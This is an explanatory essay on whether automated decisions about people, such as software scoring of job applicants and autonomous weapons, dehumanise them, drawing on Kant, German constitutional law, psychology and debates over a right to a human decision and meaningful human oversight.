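# Dehumanisation and human oversight in AI deployment: what the concepts mean and how they are measured

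## What dehumanisation, dignity and human oversight mean

Dehumanisation is the treatment or perception of a person as less than fully human, such as an animal, a machine or a tool. Writers on genocide, pornography and hospital medicine used the word long before anyone applied it to software that makes decisions about people. In debates about artificial intelligence, critics apply it to systems that score, sort, manage or target people. They say that these systems, or the organisations that run them, treat people as objects and so injure their dignity, the worth that every person has as a person. The most commonly proposed remedy is human oversight, which means assigning someone to monitor the system and intervene to reduce the harm it may do.

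Suppose a woman applies for an accounts job at a large retailer. The retailer's software compares her application with the records of past employees, predicts how well she would perform, scores her 31 out of 100 and recommends rejecting her. A recruiter with four hundred files to clear opens hers, looks at the score and approves the recommendation within a few seconds. She receives a polite rejection email. The prediction was accurate, since she would have done the job worse than the people the retailer hired, and the software did not mark her down for her sex or her postcode. What, if anything, has gone wrong?

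The two suppositions rule out error and discrimination, the most common complaints, and leave only what is distinctive about the charge of dehumanisation. If the software had confused her with another applicant, for example, anyone could object without mentioning her humanity.

### Kant's rule and the object formula

Most versions of the charge go back to Immanuel Kant. His Formula of Humanity, one statement of what he took to be the supreme principle of morality, tells us to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means." The word "merely" matters because the formula doesn't forbid all use of other people. Samuel Kerstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, points out that waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get food, and that this is usually fine. The same is true of an employer who wants an applicant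 for her labour.

To find a breach of the rule, one has to show that the retailer uses the applicant and that it does so in the forbidden way, and both are hard to show. On one account that Kerstein discusses, an agent uses another person when she intentionally does something to or with that person to reach some end, and intends the person's presence or participation to help. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a falling child does not use the spectator, who is only in the way. The rejected applicant seems rather like the spectator. The retailer does use her information, but Kerstein leaves open whether using information derived from a person counts as using the person. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), a paper on data governance, draws on Kant's formula to object to a paradigm that reduces persons to data points for algorithmic optimisation. That objection applies most directly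 if using a person's data is a way of using the person.

Philosophers have drawn several tests for using someone merely as a means from Kant's remark about a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan. Kant wrote that the lender cannot agree to this treatment or share the borrower's end. Christine Korsgaard reads this to mean that the borrower's conduct prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute. On that reading, whether the applicant chose to take part depends on whether the retailer told applicants that software would score them. Another reading asks whether the person could rationally will the agent's end alongside her own. The applicant wants the job, so she can hardly will that the retailer give it to someone better. But the same is true of everyone who loses a competition for a job, even when the judges are patient and attentive, so this reading seems to rule out too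 much. Kleingeld, who offers a new account of the conditions for using someone merely as a means, notes that philosophers widely think it impossible to state them precisely.

Kant's ethics provides another basis for the complaint, and it fits the applicant better. Kant held that we can wrong people without using them, for example by showing them contempt, because we then fail to treat them as ends. The applicant might say that nobody at the retailer considered her as someone with aims of her own. It is arguable whether a few seconds of inattention amounts to contempt, and the same complaint could be made about a recruiter who throws away a paper letter after glancing at the first line.

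German constitutional law has turned a similar idea into a legal test, the object formula, under which the state violates a person's dignity when it makes that person a mere object of others' purposes. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, applied the test in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* to a statute that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft before it could be used as a weapon. The court held the statute incompatible with human dignity wherever innocent passengers and crew were on board, because they could do nothing to escape and the state would be killing them as a means of saving others. It had no such objection to shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers, because the state would then be holding them responsible for what they had freely chosen to do. The test is whether the treatment calls into doubt the person's standing as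 a conscious subject or a bearer of rights, which the court said depends on the specific situation.

The formula directly restrains public authorities, not the retailer, although the state must also protect people against attacks on their dignity by others. If the applicant had applied to a ministry, the formula would apply, but her situation would still be very different from the passengers' because she keeps her legal standing and can look for work elsewhere. The court's reasoning about the attackers suggests asking whether her score reflects her own conduct or that of people who resemble her, a question the court had no occasion to consider in 2006. She was judged on her own conduct if the software marked her down for deadlines she missed, but not if it did so because former employees with similar careers left early, even if the prediction turned out to be accurate.

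### Objectification and the two forms of dehumanisation

Kant's rule and the object formula each lead to a single overall judgement. Martha Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, divided the idea of treating a person as a thing into seven features and argued that none of them implies any other. Her examples came from novels and a magazine, and most concerned sex, but the list applies fairly easily to the applicant.

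| Feature | How the objectifier treats the person | The rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | As a tool for the objectifier's purposes | Present to the extent that it is in all hiring |
| Denial of autonomy | As lacking self-determination | Partly present: she chose to apply, but has no say in how the retailer judges her |
| Inertness | As lacking agency, and perhaps activity | Present: nothing she does after sending the form can affect the result |
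| Fungibility | As interchangeable with other people or things | Clearly present: anyone with the same entries would get the same 31 points |
| Violability | As something one may break or break into | Absent, unless the software digs through her private life |
| Ownership | As something one can own, buy or sell | Absent, though a vendor might sell her profile |
| Denial of subjectivity | As something whose feelings and experience do not count | Clearly present: no step in the process takes account of them |

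Nussbaum called "objectification" a "relatively loose cluster-term", which people sometimes apply on the strength of one feature but more often when several occur together. She thought some forms are always morally problematic, while others may be good or bad depending on the context. Her comparison of a ballpoint pen with a Monet painting shows how differently we can treat two objects. We treat the pen as a tool that any other pen could replace. The painting has an owner and no feelings, but we think that no other painting could replace it and that nobody may damage it.

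The retailer's treatment of the applicant is closer to the treatment of the pen. The strongest resemblance is fungibility, but a defender of scoring would see that as a merit. An examiner who marks scripts without seeing the names makes candidates interchangeable on purpose, so that equal work earns equal marks. Fungibility alone is therefore not enough to justify the charge. The denial of subjectivity is harder to defend in this way, although an employer might say that applicants' feelings are irrelevant to who should get a job.

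In *Dehumanization* (2006), the social psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two forms of dehumanisation by the human qualities that a perceiver denies to another person. In animalistic dehumanisation, the perceiver denies qualities that set humans apart from animals, such as refinement, self-control, moral sensibility and higher thought. This form tends to come with disgust or contempt and is typical of ethnic hatred. In mechanistic dehumanisation, the perceiver denies qualities that belong to human nature whether or not animals share them, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and individual agency. The other person comes to look cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable, like an object or an automaton, and the perceiver usually feels indifference.

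The distinction has some experimental support. In three studies, Haslam and his colleagues asked participants how far personality traits were unique to humans and how far they were part of human nature. The two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. In a test of automatic associations, participants linked artists more with animals and businesspeople more with automata. Undergraduates also attributed more human nature to themselves than to the average student, which suggests that the mechanistic form, at least when mild, does not require hostility or an enemy group.

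If either form fits the applicant, it is the mechanistic one, since nobody at the retailer despises her. But Haslam's concept describes how a perceiver sees somebody, and scoring software does not see her as anything. Any dehumanisation in his sense would have to come from the recruiter, the managers or the designers, and establishing it would require finding out how they think of applicants. Haslam named technology as a typical setting for the mechanistic form, drawing on critics who said machines and computers made human life machine-like, but his trait studies did not test that claim.

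### Digital dehumanisation, and three claims in one word

The newest of these terms, digital dehumanisation, comes from Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. The campaign's *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), written by Catherine Connolly, defines it as "the process whereby humans are reduced to data", which is then used for decisions or actions that harm their lives. Connolly says the process also deprives people of dignity, demeans their humanity, and removes or replaces human involvement or responsibility. Her examples include exam grades, loan refusals, wrongful arrests and, at the severe end, weapons that match sensor readings against a target profile. She concedes that automated decisions based on digitised information are "not always problematic".

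The applicant seems to qualify, at least if the recruiter's click does not count as real involvement. The definition excludes a second applicant, whom the same software scored at 90 and the retailer hired after the same few seconds, because the decision did her no harm. This is a little odd, since the retailer reduced both women to data in exactly the same way. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) to its convention on AI says that the use of AI should not dehumanise individuals, undermine their agency or reduce them to "mere data points", whether or not the result is bad. "Mere" has the same function here as "merely" has in Kant, and the report does not specify when treating someone as a data point becomes treating them as a mere data point.

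Someone who uses the word "dehumanising" may mean that the retailer wrongs the applicant, that she feels less than human, or that other people come to see her as less human. These claims are easily confused in a real case, such as that of Ibrahim Diallo, which Stahl and colleagues (2023) describe in *Dignity*. Diallo's access card stopped working at his Los Angeles office in 2017. An automated system had dismissed him for no reason his manager could find, and security staff walked him out of the building. Three weeks later the manager traced the fault to a former employee who had failed to approve an action. Diallo had lost his job without cause, he described the system's message as "soulless", and those who watched him leave may have taken him for a thief. Even that suspicion would not quite be dehumanisation, because people who suspect someone of theft still see him as a person responsible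 for his actions.

The claim that the retailer wrongs the applicant is a moral one. It depends partly on facts, such as what the software measured, what the retailer told her and whether anyone could have changed the result. It also depends on what employers owe applicants, which no survey can settle. The claim may be true even if she never learns about the software and feels nothing.

Sceptics about dignity also attack this claim. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a "useless concept" that could be dropped from ethical debate with no loss of content, and proposed testing this by deleting the word and seeing whether anything is missing. Stahl and colleagues find that nothing is missing in Diallo's case, where the wrong is obvious without it. The wrong is also not unique to machines. In Australia between 2001 and 2015, employees who claimed unfair dismissal won 47 to 48 per cent of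 the time, presumably mostly against human managers. Stahl and colleagues would keep dignity's priority for extremes such as torture and slavery, and treat it in AI ethics as one value among several.

The accurately scored applicant is a harder test than Diallo because her score contained no mistake. Even without the word "dignity", we can say that she got no reasons, no hearing and hardly any attention. Defenders of the concept have to explain why those things matter when they would not have changed the outcome, while sceptics have to either explain why they matter without appealing to something very like dignity or accept that they do not matter.

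The claim that the applicant feels less than human is psychological, so the evidence has to come from her and people like her. Brison and Caesens (2023), in *The Relationship Between Workplace Ostracism and Organizational Dehumanization*, studied a related feeling, organisational dehumanisation, which is an employee's perception that the employer treats staff as tools or interchangeable parts. In a survey of 256 employees, those who were ignored at work reported more of it. A survey at a single moment cannot show which came first, so the researchers also had 199 people read short scenarios that varied the ostracism, and found that ostracism increased the feeling. An equivalent study of the applicant would give people the same rejection, from software in one group and from a person in the other. The comparison group is essential because employees in the first survey, which was about ostracism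 rather than algorithms, already averaged 4.33 on a seven-point scale with items such as "My organization treats me as if I were an object".

Whether other people come to see the applicant as less human depends on how the recruiter, and others in the same position, perceive her. Researchers could test this by assigning some recruiters to work from scores and others to read full applications from the same people, then asking both groups how much warmth, emotion or agency they attribute to the applicants. The applicant's own feelings are not evidence of how recruiters see her. If working from scores did lead recruiters to see applicants as less human, that would be a reason to worry about later applicants, but it would not show that the retailer had wronged this particular woman.

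### Who decides and who oversees

In automated decision-making, software reaches a decision about a person with little or no human involvement. In decision support, software scores or recommends, and a person formally decides. The retailer has formally bought decision support, but if the recruiter approves whatever the score suggests, the score determines the outcome. Human involvement is called meaningful when the person can change the outcome rather than just sign it off, and legal tests for this vary. The recruiter's haste may come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, or from having four hundred files to clear.

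An overseer is the person whose job is to monitor a system and override or stop it where needed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an overseer needs to be effective: causal power, epistemic access (enough understanding of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The recruiter has causal power, because they can choose the option next to the reject button, but a glance at a number gives them very little epistemic access. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

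Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system's operation and output and to intervene when there is a risk to reduce. They separate oversight from the task that the AI system executes or assists. In their hospital example, a radiologist who reads a scan with the help of an AI tool is doing the task, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is overseeing it. Under this definition, it is unclear whether the recruiter is an overseer. If the recruiter's job is to choose whom to interview, the software is an aid, and someone else should oversee both the recruiter and the software. If the job is to catch the software's mistakes, the recruiter is an overseer but, on this evidence, does the job poorly.

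Overseers also differ in how closely they deal with the person concerned. The same paper defines real-time oversight as halting or correcting single outputs before they do harm, and systemic oversight as watching how a system behaves over many cases and then retraining or redesigning it. An analyst at the retailer who compares rejection rates month by month might notice that the software marks down older applicants, which a recruiter who approves one file at a time would probably miss. But the analyst never considers this applicant individually. The analyst may be the better safeguard if the applicant's complaint is that the software is inaccurate or biased, but systemic oversight, however well it works, does not address a complaint that nobody paid attention to her.

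Some hold that nobody should leave certain decisions about people to a machine, however accurate it is. Stop Killer Robots makes this case most forcefully about weapons, arguing that giving machines power over life and death undermines human dignity. Organisational psychologists such as Brison and Caesens focus on the employer, and count abusive supervisors, ostracism and bureaucracy, along with new technology, among the sources of dehumanisation. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) accepts the use of software in the process, provided that a genuine human in the loop remains for every consequential decision. Sceptics who follow Macklin reply that the wrongs in such cases can be described more plainly as error, unfairness or secrecy, and that the concept of dignity adds nothing further.

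## The view that some decisions about people must not be left to machines

Suppose the retailer stops asking a recruiter to approve the software's scores. The software now rejects every applicant below 50 points and sends the email itself. The applicant with 31 points is rejected as before, and the prediction behind the decision is still accurate. People who think machines must not make certain decisions about people believe the retailer may still have wronged her.

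The idea is easiest to accept in a criminal case. If a judge with reliable hunches convicted a guilty man without a trial, the verdict would be correct, but the man could still complain about how the judge reached it. *AI vs Human Dignity* (Le Moli, 2022) similarly argues that human dignity can require a person to decide even where a machine would perform better, so the law must sometimes insist on what Le Moli calls human "underperformance". A complaint about how someone was treated would apply even if the machine's decisions were always correct.

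Hardly anyone applies this view to every decision that software makes. It matters most for decisions that affect someone's ability to shape their life, such as those about work, schooling, housing, welfare or asylum. Its defenders object to automating these decisions for several separate reasons, and a system that avoids one objection may still be open to another.

### Data about other people

The retailer's software scores the applicant by patterns in the records of past employees, so it judges her by data about other people. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues add in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) that when the process is fully automated, usually nobody considers any other information about the person or her situation.

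Supporters of this view argue that anyone making an important decision about a person should consider that person's own conduct and circumstances. An employer who relies entirely on a predictive score considers only how other people with similar records turned out. They conclude that the employer fails to treat the person as an individual, even if the prediction is correct.

On this view, the truth of the prediction counts for little because the score would have been 31 even if the prediction had been false. Another woman with identical entries might have been an excellent accountant, and the software would have rejected her too. The software is accurate about people with those entries as a group, but it was partly luck that it was right about this woman.

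The first premise needs some limit, because no employer can find out everything about everyone. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, takes one from the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson. For Eidelson, treating someone as an individual means giving proper weight to evidence of how she has shaped her own life, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably available, and not disparaging her capacity to make her own choices. Suppose the applicant left her last job after five months to care for her father, and studied for an accounting exam at night. If the form has room only for dates, the software records a short job followed by a gap, even though the retailer could have learned the rest by asking.

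A ruling on automated credit decisions by Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal gives some support to this view. Orwat and colleagues report that the tribunal objected to assessing a borrower's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. It also objected to the use of characteristics that discrimination law protects, so the ruling supports the view less strongly than if it had rested on the first objection alone.

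### Reasons and a hearing

Suppose the applicant asks why she scored 31, and the retailer tells her she lost nine points for the short job and six for sending the form after midnight. That explains the score but does not justify the rejection unless someone can say what sending a form after midnight has to do with keeping accounts. Orwat and colleagues hold that algorithms cannot give reasons and justifications for decisions, because people have to interpret and defend the data. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Orwat cites, thinks dignity requires that people be able to learn of causes, not just correlations, before anyone acts on a prediction about them.

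The argument is that anyone who refuses a person something important owes her a justification she can examine and dispute. A system that only finds correlations cannot produce one, so an organisation that leaves the decision to such a system cannot give her one. Secret or unintelligible criteria also make it harder to defend the decision by saying she consented when she applied, because she could not have known what she was agreeing to.

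The complaint that nobody heard her is different, because a retailer could give her a faultless explanation of its decision without ever having let her speak. Orwat draws on the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Margot Kaminski for the view that an automated decision turns people into objects when it leaves them no way to express their individuality. A person with a lot at stake in a decision should be able to contribute to it. If nothing she says can have any effect, the organisation treats her purely as material for the decision, and this is wrong even if her contribution would not have changed the outcome. This last claim is the hardest to defend, but the comparison with a trial supports it best, since we do not usually think that a court may skip the defence's speech whenever the evidence is overwhelming.

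Two German lawyers, Mario Martini and David Nink, take a narrower view, which Orwat also discusses. They argue that an authority disregards a person's standing as a subject only when it imposes an adverse result and gives her no adequate way to defend herself, not whenever it analyses her data with an algorithm. It can avoid this by telling her that software made the decision, explaining the main reasons if she asks, and letting her put her side and obtain a review. On this view, the retailer could keep its software if it ran a proper appeal. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation rests on a similar idea. Orwat doubts that such rights protect people well in practice, because applicants have to discover that software rejected them and then justify asking for a human to intervene, and many will give up before that.

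### Profiles and the German court

A retailer that took these complaints seriously might try to learn much more about each applicant by buying her shopping history, reading her posts and estimating her moods from them. The software would then find the pharmacy receipts that explain her short job. But she could complain about the profiling itself. Orwat and colleagues name comprehensive personality profiles, or "super scores", as another possible violation of dignity, because they imply total surveillance.

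This argument assumes that people need some control over how others see them if they are to shape their own lives. A profile that combines records of someone's work, spending, health and friendships gives others a picture of her that she can neither see nor correct. Anyone who uses it to decide her prospects deprives her of that control. Accuracy does not remove the problem and may well make it worse, since an accurate profile exposes more of her than one full of mistakes. Orwat therefore considers even an accurate profile, the ideal case, problematic when it overpowers people's own say over how others see them.

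Germany's constitutional court arrived at this idea long before machine learning was common. In its microcensus decision of 1969, the court said that the state may not compulsorily register and catalogue a person's entire personality, as though the person were a thing that could be inventoried in every respect. In its census judgment of 15 December 1983, it derived a right to informational self-determination from human dignity and the free development of personality. This right lets individuals decide, in principle, how their personal data are disclosed and used. Besides protecting secrecy, the court was concerned that people who do not know what the authorities have stored about them may become reluctant to use their freedoms. It allowed the census but struck down provisions that let officials use the answers to correct local registers and for other administrative purposes.

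The 2006 ruling on hijacked aircraft shows the object formula at its strictest. Under the ruling, the authorities could not justify shooting down a plane with passengers aboard, even if they were right about the hijackers' plans and about how many people on the ground they would save. It made no difference that the passengers were going to die anyway, because the court held that human life has the same protection however little of it remains. The court also refused to assume that people consent to being shot down by boarding a plane. Opponents of automated decisions can argue from this that neither a correct forecast nor a larger total benefit excuses treating someone as a mere object. They still have to show that scoring an applicant treats her as a mere object, which is harder when, unlike the passengers, she can go elsewhere.

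In each case the court's answer depended on what the person could still do under the state's treatment. According to Orwat, the constitutional commentator Wolfram Höfling proposes asking whether any mechanisms still secure a person's status as a subject when she depends on those who treat her as an object. This test fits the census judgment, where limiting the answers to statistical use was enough of a safeguard. It also explains the court's concerns in a 2023 ruling on police data analysis that linking existing databases can come close to producing full profiles, and that self-learning systems may become too hard to scrutinise.

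In a 2019 decision on the right to be forgotten, the court said that a private company's duties towards individuals can come close to the state's, or even equal them, when the company's dominance resembles the state's. A single retailer is unlikely to be that dominant, but a scoring company that most employers used might be. None of these rulings holds that a decision violates dignity simply because no human made it.

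### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, hold that in a democracy the people who judge should be able, in principle, to find themselves in the place of the people they judge. They would still object to using a system as a judge if it had none of the faults described so far, let people make their case in full, explained its decisions well and respected their privacy.

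Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that democratic citizens rule themselves, so one citizen's judgment of another should be an act between equals. This requires the judge to be exposed to the same process and its effects. Software cannot be prosecuted or imprisoned, so they think it should not judge people, who can be, even if it outperforms human judges by every other measure. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who listens to the defendant can think "there but for the grace of God go I", and might be the one on trial next year. They consider this one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim it is why juries came into existence.

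The role reversal is often rather theoretical. A judge with a secure salary and a good pension is very unlikely ever to claim unemployment benefit, and a claimant might find little comfort in the possibility. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes the more fundamental objection that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. For instance, if the purpose is to restrain judges who might otherwise be callous, a machine that has no contempt for anyone may not need the restraint.

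In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that a humane legal system needs mercy and that judges who could be in the defendant's place are more able to show it. They consider mercy impossible to automate, even in principle. One possible reason is that if a programmer wrote a rule shortening sentences under certain conditions, a defendant who met them would be entitled to the shorter sentence, and nobody would have shown him mercy.

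A similar view appears in Catholic teaching, applied to decisions outside the courtroom. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) warned that sensitive decisions about employment, credit, public services and even reputation could pass entirely to automated systems. He wrote that such systems have no compassion, mercy or hope that a person might change, and cannot forgive, so giving them these decisions can exclude people in new ways. He also warned that systems that look neutral can reinforce their designers' stereotypes. This second warning is about bias, so it does not cover an applicant whom the software scored without bias.

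The remark about change does help her. A model trained on records predicts from the past, and Orwat describes feedback loops in which predictions become data for later predictions, so that people can hardly escape a classification by their own efforts. A recruiter can decide to believe someone who says she has changed, but a model will raise her score only if earlier people who said the same went on to do well. Whether that is a defect depends on how valuable a recruiter's trust is when it is probably misplaced, and on who is harmed if it is.

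### Huq's case for better machine decisions

The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the fullest argument against the view in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers decisions that American officials make in large numbers and that software can predict fairly well, such as those about welfare and bail. He begins with a case that seems to favour his opponents. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was found only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but denies that it supports a general right to a human decision.

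He thinks the argument from dignity assumes, without evidence, that human officials show people more respect than machines do. In a busy welfare office, a claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who deals with her in minutes and may dislike her. An impersonal machine could spare her that. This is a fair objection to anyone who compares software with an ideal official, and the grounds above give no reason to prefer a rude official who does not listen. But it does not weaken the case for an official who listens properly, which is presumably what defenders of human decisions want.

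Huq observes that the state often gives no reasons for its decisions. The US Supreme Court gives no explanation for refusing to hear most cases, and police officers stop people in the street without stating their grounds. He also argues that machine decisions have reasons behind them, which people supplied when they chose the goal, the data and the features. Those reasons may be harder to adjust afterwards than a judge's. However, they are reasons for a policy. The applicant could learn from them why the retailer counts short jobs against people in general, but she wants to know why hers should count against her, given why she left.

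Huq worries mainly that hearings may produce more mistakes than they correct. If only those who lose may appeal to a human, people with money or education will probably appeal more often, some people will lie, and officials will have no easy way to tell who is lying. If an undeserving claimant wins, a needier one may go without. Huq cites federal sentencing in the United States as a warning. After the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. He adds that when an appeal reveals a fact the software did not use, it is better to improve the software for everyone. He would give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", and would have Taylor ask whether the system that classified her was flawed, since any system will sometimes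 make mistakes.

If the purpose of human review is to reduce mistakes, this argument is strong and puts the burden of proof on those who want the review. It is much weaker against the claim that a correct decision can wrong someone, because that claim does not depend on the number of mistakes. Huq responds to that claim by suggesting that the demand for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" about how one deals with the state. But he concedes that he may have no complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their taking part as responsible equals.

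Huq also thinks that mercy cannot be the basis of a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. That is true, but a prisoner with no right to a pardon might still have a right to have his petition read by someone who could grant one, and Henderson and Brennan-Marquez need only this weaker claim.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses Huq's proposal and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade in time. Huq also expects that what seems dehumanising now may seem sensible to our children. They may be right that the feeling will change, but people have got used to many things that were wrong. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) objects to justifying machine decisions by pointing to human failings, because deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations that the comparison leaves out.

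Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is closer to Huq. He examines the aims people have had for the right, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. But he still shares the concern behind it, and wants the law to foster human agency without relying only on a human in the loop.

### Officials who also generalise

A simpler objection to the complaint about data on other people is that human officials rely on such data too. A bank manager who refuses a loan to a man with two defaults is thinking of other borrowers who defaulted. The voting age treats every seventeen-year-old as immature. If the applicant's recruiter distrusts short jobs, the distrust comes from earlier recruits. The recruiter has probably seen fewer of them than the software's records cover, and remembers them less exactly. Orwat accepts that generalising is ethically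 problematic whether a person or an algorithm does it, and notes that philosophers disagree about when treating someone as a member of a group is wrong.

One reply is that an age limit is public, and citizens can argue about whether it makes sense. Categories that emerge from machine learning are often unintelligible to the people in them and to outsiders, so nobody can debate whether they have any causal connection with what they predict. This is a good objection to obscure models, but it would not apply to a retailer that published a short scorecard, with fixed points for qualifications and experience, and used software to add them up.

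Another reply is that people can use discretion. The bank manager can set the pattern aside when a borrower explains that both defaults happened during a divorce. Citron argues that officials need this freedom to consider mitigating circumstances, which an algorithm cannot do, and to weigh competing interests where a rule uses vague terms. Huq answers that many rules deliberately leave no room for discretion. If the law makes a benefit depend on income alone, a moving explanation is irrelevant whether a person or a machine decides. Discretion therefore matters most where the standard leaves room for judgment, as it usually does in hiring, though a recruiter with four hundred files will seldom use it.

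Defenders of the view have a stronger argument about scale. A prejudiced recruiter affects the people who apply to one shop, and a rejected applicant can try the shop next door. If every shop on the street uses the same scoring product, she gets the same score at all of them. Orwat warns that a widely used system can disadvantage a large part of the population even when its error rate looks low. But this is an objection to a single standard governing every opening, and a national licensing board staffed entirely by humans could do the same harm.

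### Software that can listen and explain

Orwat and colleagues wrote in November 2022 that algorithms do not give reasons. That has since become hard to maintain, because language models, AI systems that read and write ordinary text, can hold a conversation, read a file of evidence and write a decision that responds to it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in appeals about unemployment benefits. The tool would take the hearing transcript and documents, analyse whether the claim should succeed, and recommend a ruling. At least one human referee would review the recommendation, then sign or revise it, and the state's employment department would investigate any disagreement. The aim was to cut the time spent on each ruling from three hours to five minutes.

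Nevada kept the referee, but suppose the retailer has none and uses its system to interview the applicant instead. The interview covers the gap, her father and the exam. The system then raises her score to 44 and generates a letter explaining why that is still too low. How much of her complaint would remain?

The complaint that nobody considered further facts about her no longer applies. The system still relies on patterns from other people's lives to decide what a nursing break implies, but so would an experienced recruiter. The complaint about a hearing no longer applies either, if being heard means that what she says can change the result. Martini and Nink's version of that complaint requires little more than this. The complaint remains if being heard means that another person has understood her. Defenders of the view would then have to explain why a person's understanding matters when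 it makes no difference to the answer. The most natural explanation is close to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's idea of judgment between equals.

A fluent rejection letter may give excellent reasons that are not the ones the system used, in which case the applicant would be disputing reasons that had no bearing on her rejection. People do this too, and Huq thinks that human decisions may be about as opaque as those of machines. With software, however, the retailer can run the case again. If the letter cites a missing qualification, someone can add the qualification, change nothing else, and see whether the score rises. An interview can't be repeated this way because the recruiter would remember the first one. If the stated reasons passed such tests, and the retailer accepted responsibility for them, little would seem to remain of the argument that machines cannot justify decisions.

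The argument about profiles becomes stronger, because the system had to collect information about her father's illness to treat the applicant as an individual, and a more careful assessment would require more. Orwat recognises this dilemma and proposes letting the people concerned control the data themselves. Where a decision requires careful judgement of someone's situation, he would also involve human decision-makers who can gather what they need. But a human who read the whole profile would expose her just as much, so this argument is a reason against building such profiles and does not require that a person make the decision.

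Role-reversibility, with the mercy it is supposed to make possible, is the only ground that requires a human decision-maker however capable the software becomes. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson developed this argument for criminal trials, where the state judges a citizen and may imprison her. A recruiter can likewise imagine being a job applicant, and may become one. But a private employer owes an applicant neither a job nor a share in self-government, so it is much less clear whether she can demand that a person who could be in her position make the decision.

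## The dignity argument against autonomous weapons

The case for requiring a human decision-maker is stronger when a state decides whether to kill someone, because the person killed cannot appeal. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. Opponents say that these weapons violate the dignity of the people they kill, and many say this is true even when a soldier could lawfully have killed the same people.

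### Sensors and target profiles

An autonomous weapon has one or more sensors, such as a camera, a heat detector or a pressure plate. Before the attack, people give it a target profile, a general description of what to strike in terms the sensors can measure. Software compares the readings with the profile, and the weapon fires when they match. Stop Killer Robots quotes a summary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that "it is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user." The user knows what kind of thing the weapon will hit, but not which one, or exactly where and when.

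Some target profiles describe only objects. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, listed Israel's Harpy, which finds and destroys radar transmitters, and the Phalanx gun, which protects American warships from missiles. He also listed sentry robots on the border between the two Koreas that detect targets by infrared. Human operators controlled these robots, but the robots also had an automatic mode.

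The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS), treats a weapon as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, even if a person chose the class of targets beforehand. A drone whose pilot fires by remote control is not autonomous. Heyns thought that a supervisor who can override a weapon might have too little time, and too little access to the information behind the machine's choice, to make any difference. The weapon would then be autonomous in effect.

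Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle over a wood for two hours and attack anything that matches its target profile, a human-shaped heat source holding a rifle. A conscript walks out from under the trees, the sensor readings match the profile, and the drone kills him. He was an enemy soldier on duty, so the laws of war allowed the attack. No civilian was nearby, and the commander accepts full responsibility. Has anyone wronged the conscript?

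### The charge without error or impunity

Most objections to autonomous weapons do not apply to the conscript's death. Some objections concern error. Spoljaric (2024), in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric to the Vienna Conference*, asked how users can tell that an attack will not cause excessive civilian harm if they do not know what, where or when the weapon will strike. Her colleague Laurent Gisel, in an interview reproduced in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, pointed out that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon and before it fires. Other objections concern accountability, since nobody can punish a machine and its behaviour may be too unpredictable for it to be fair to blame the operator.

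Better sensors might resolve the first set of objections, and a law making commanders liable might resolve the second. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer (2019) urged campaigners to put dignity first, partly because arguments based on the weapons' present failings weaken as the technology improves. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds made the same distinction before the UN talks of November 2026, saying that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology" (Alabama Public Radio, *Killer robots*, 2026).

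Heyns asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if the machines obeyed the law and saved lives on average. He meant enemy fighters as well as civilians. He argued that a human being should make the decision and bear the moral burden of each death. According to JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013), he told the Council that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death.

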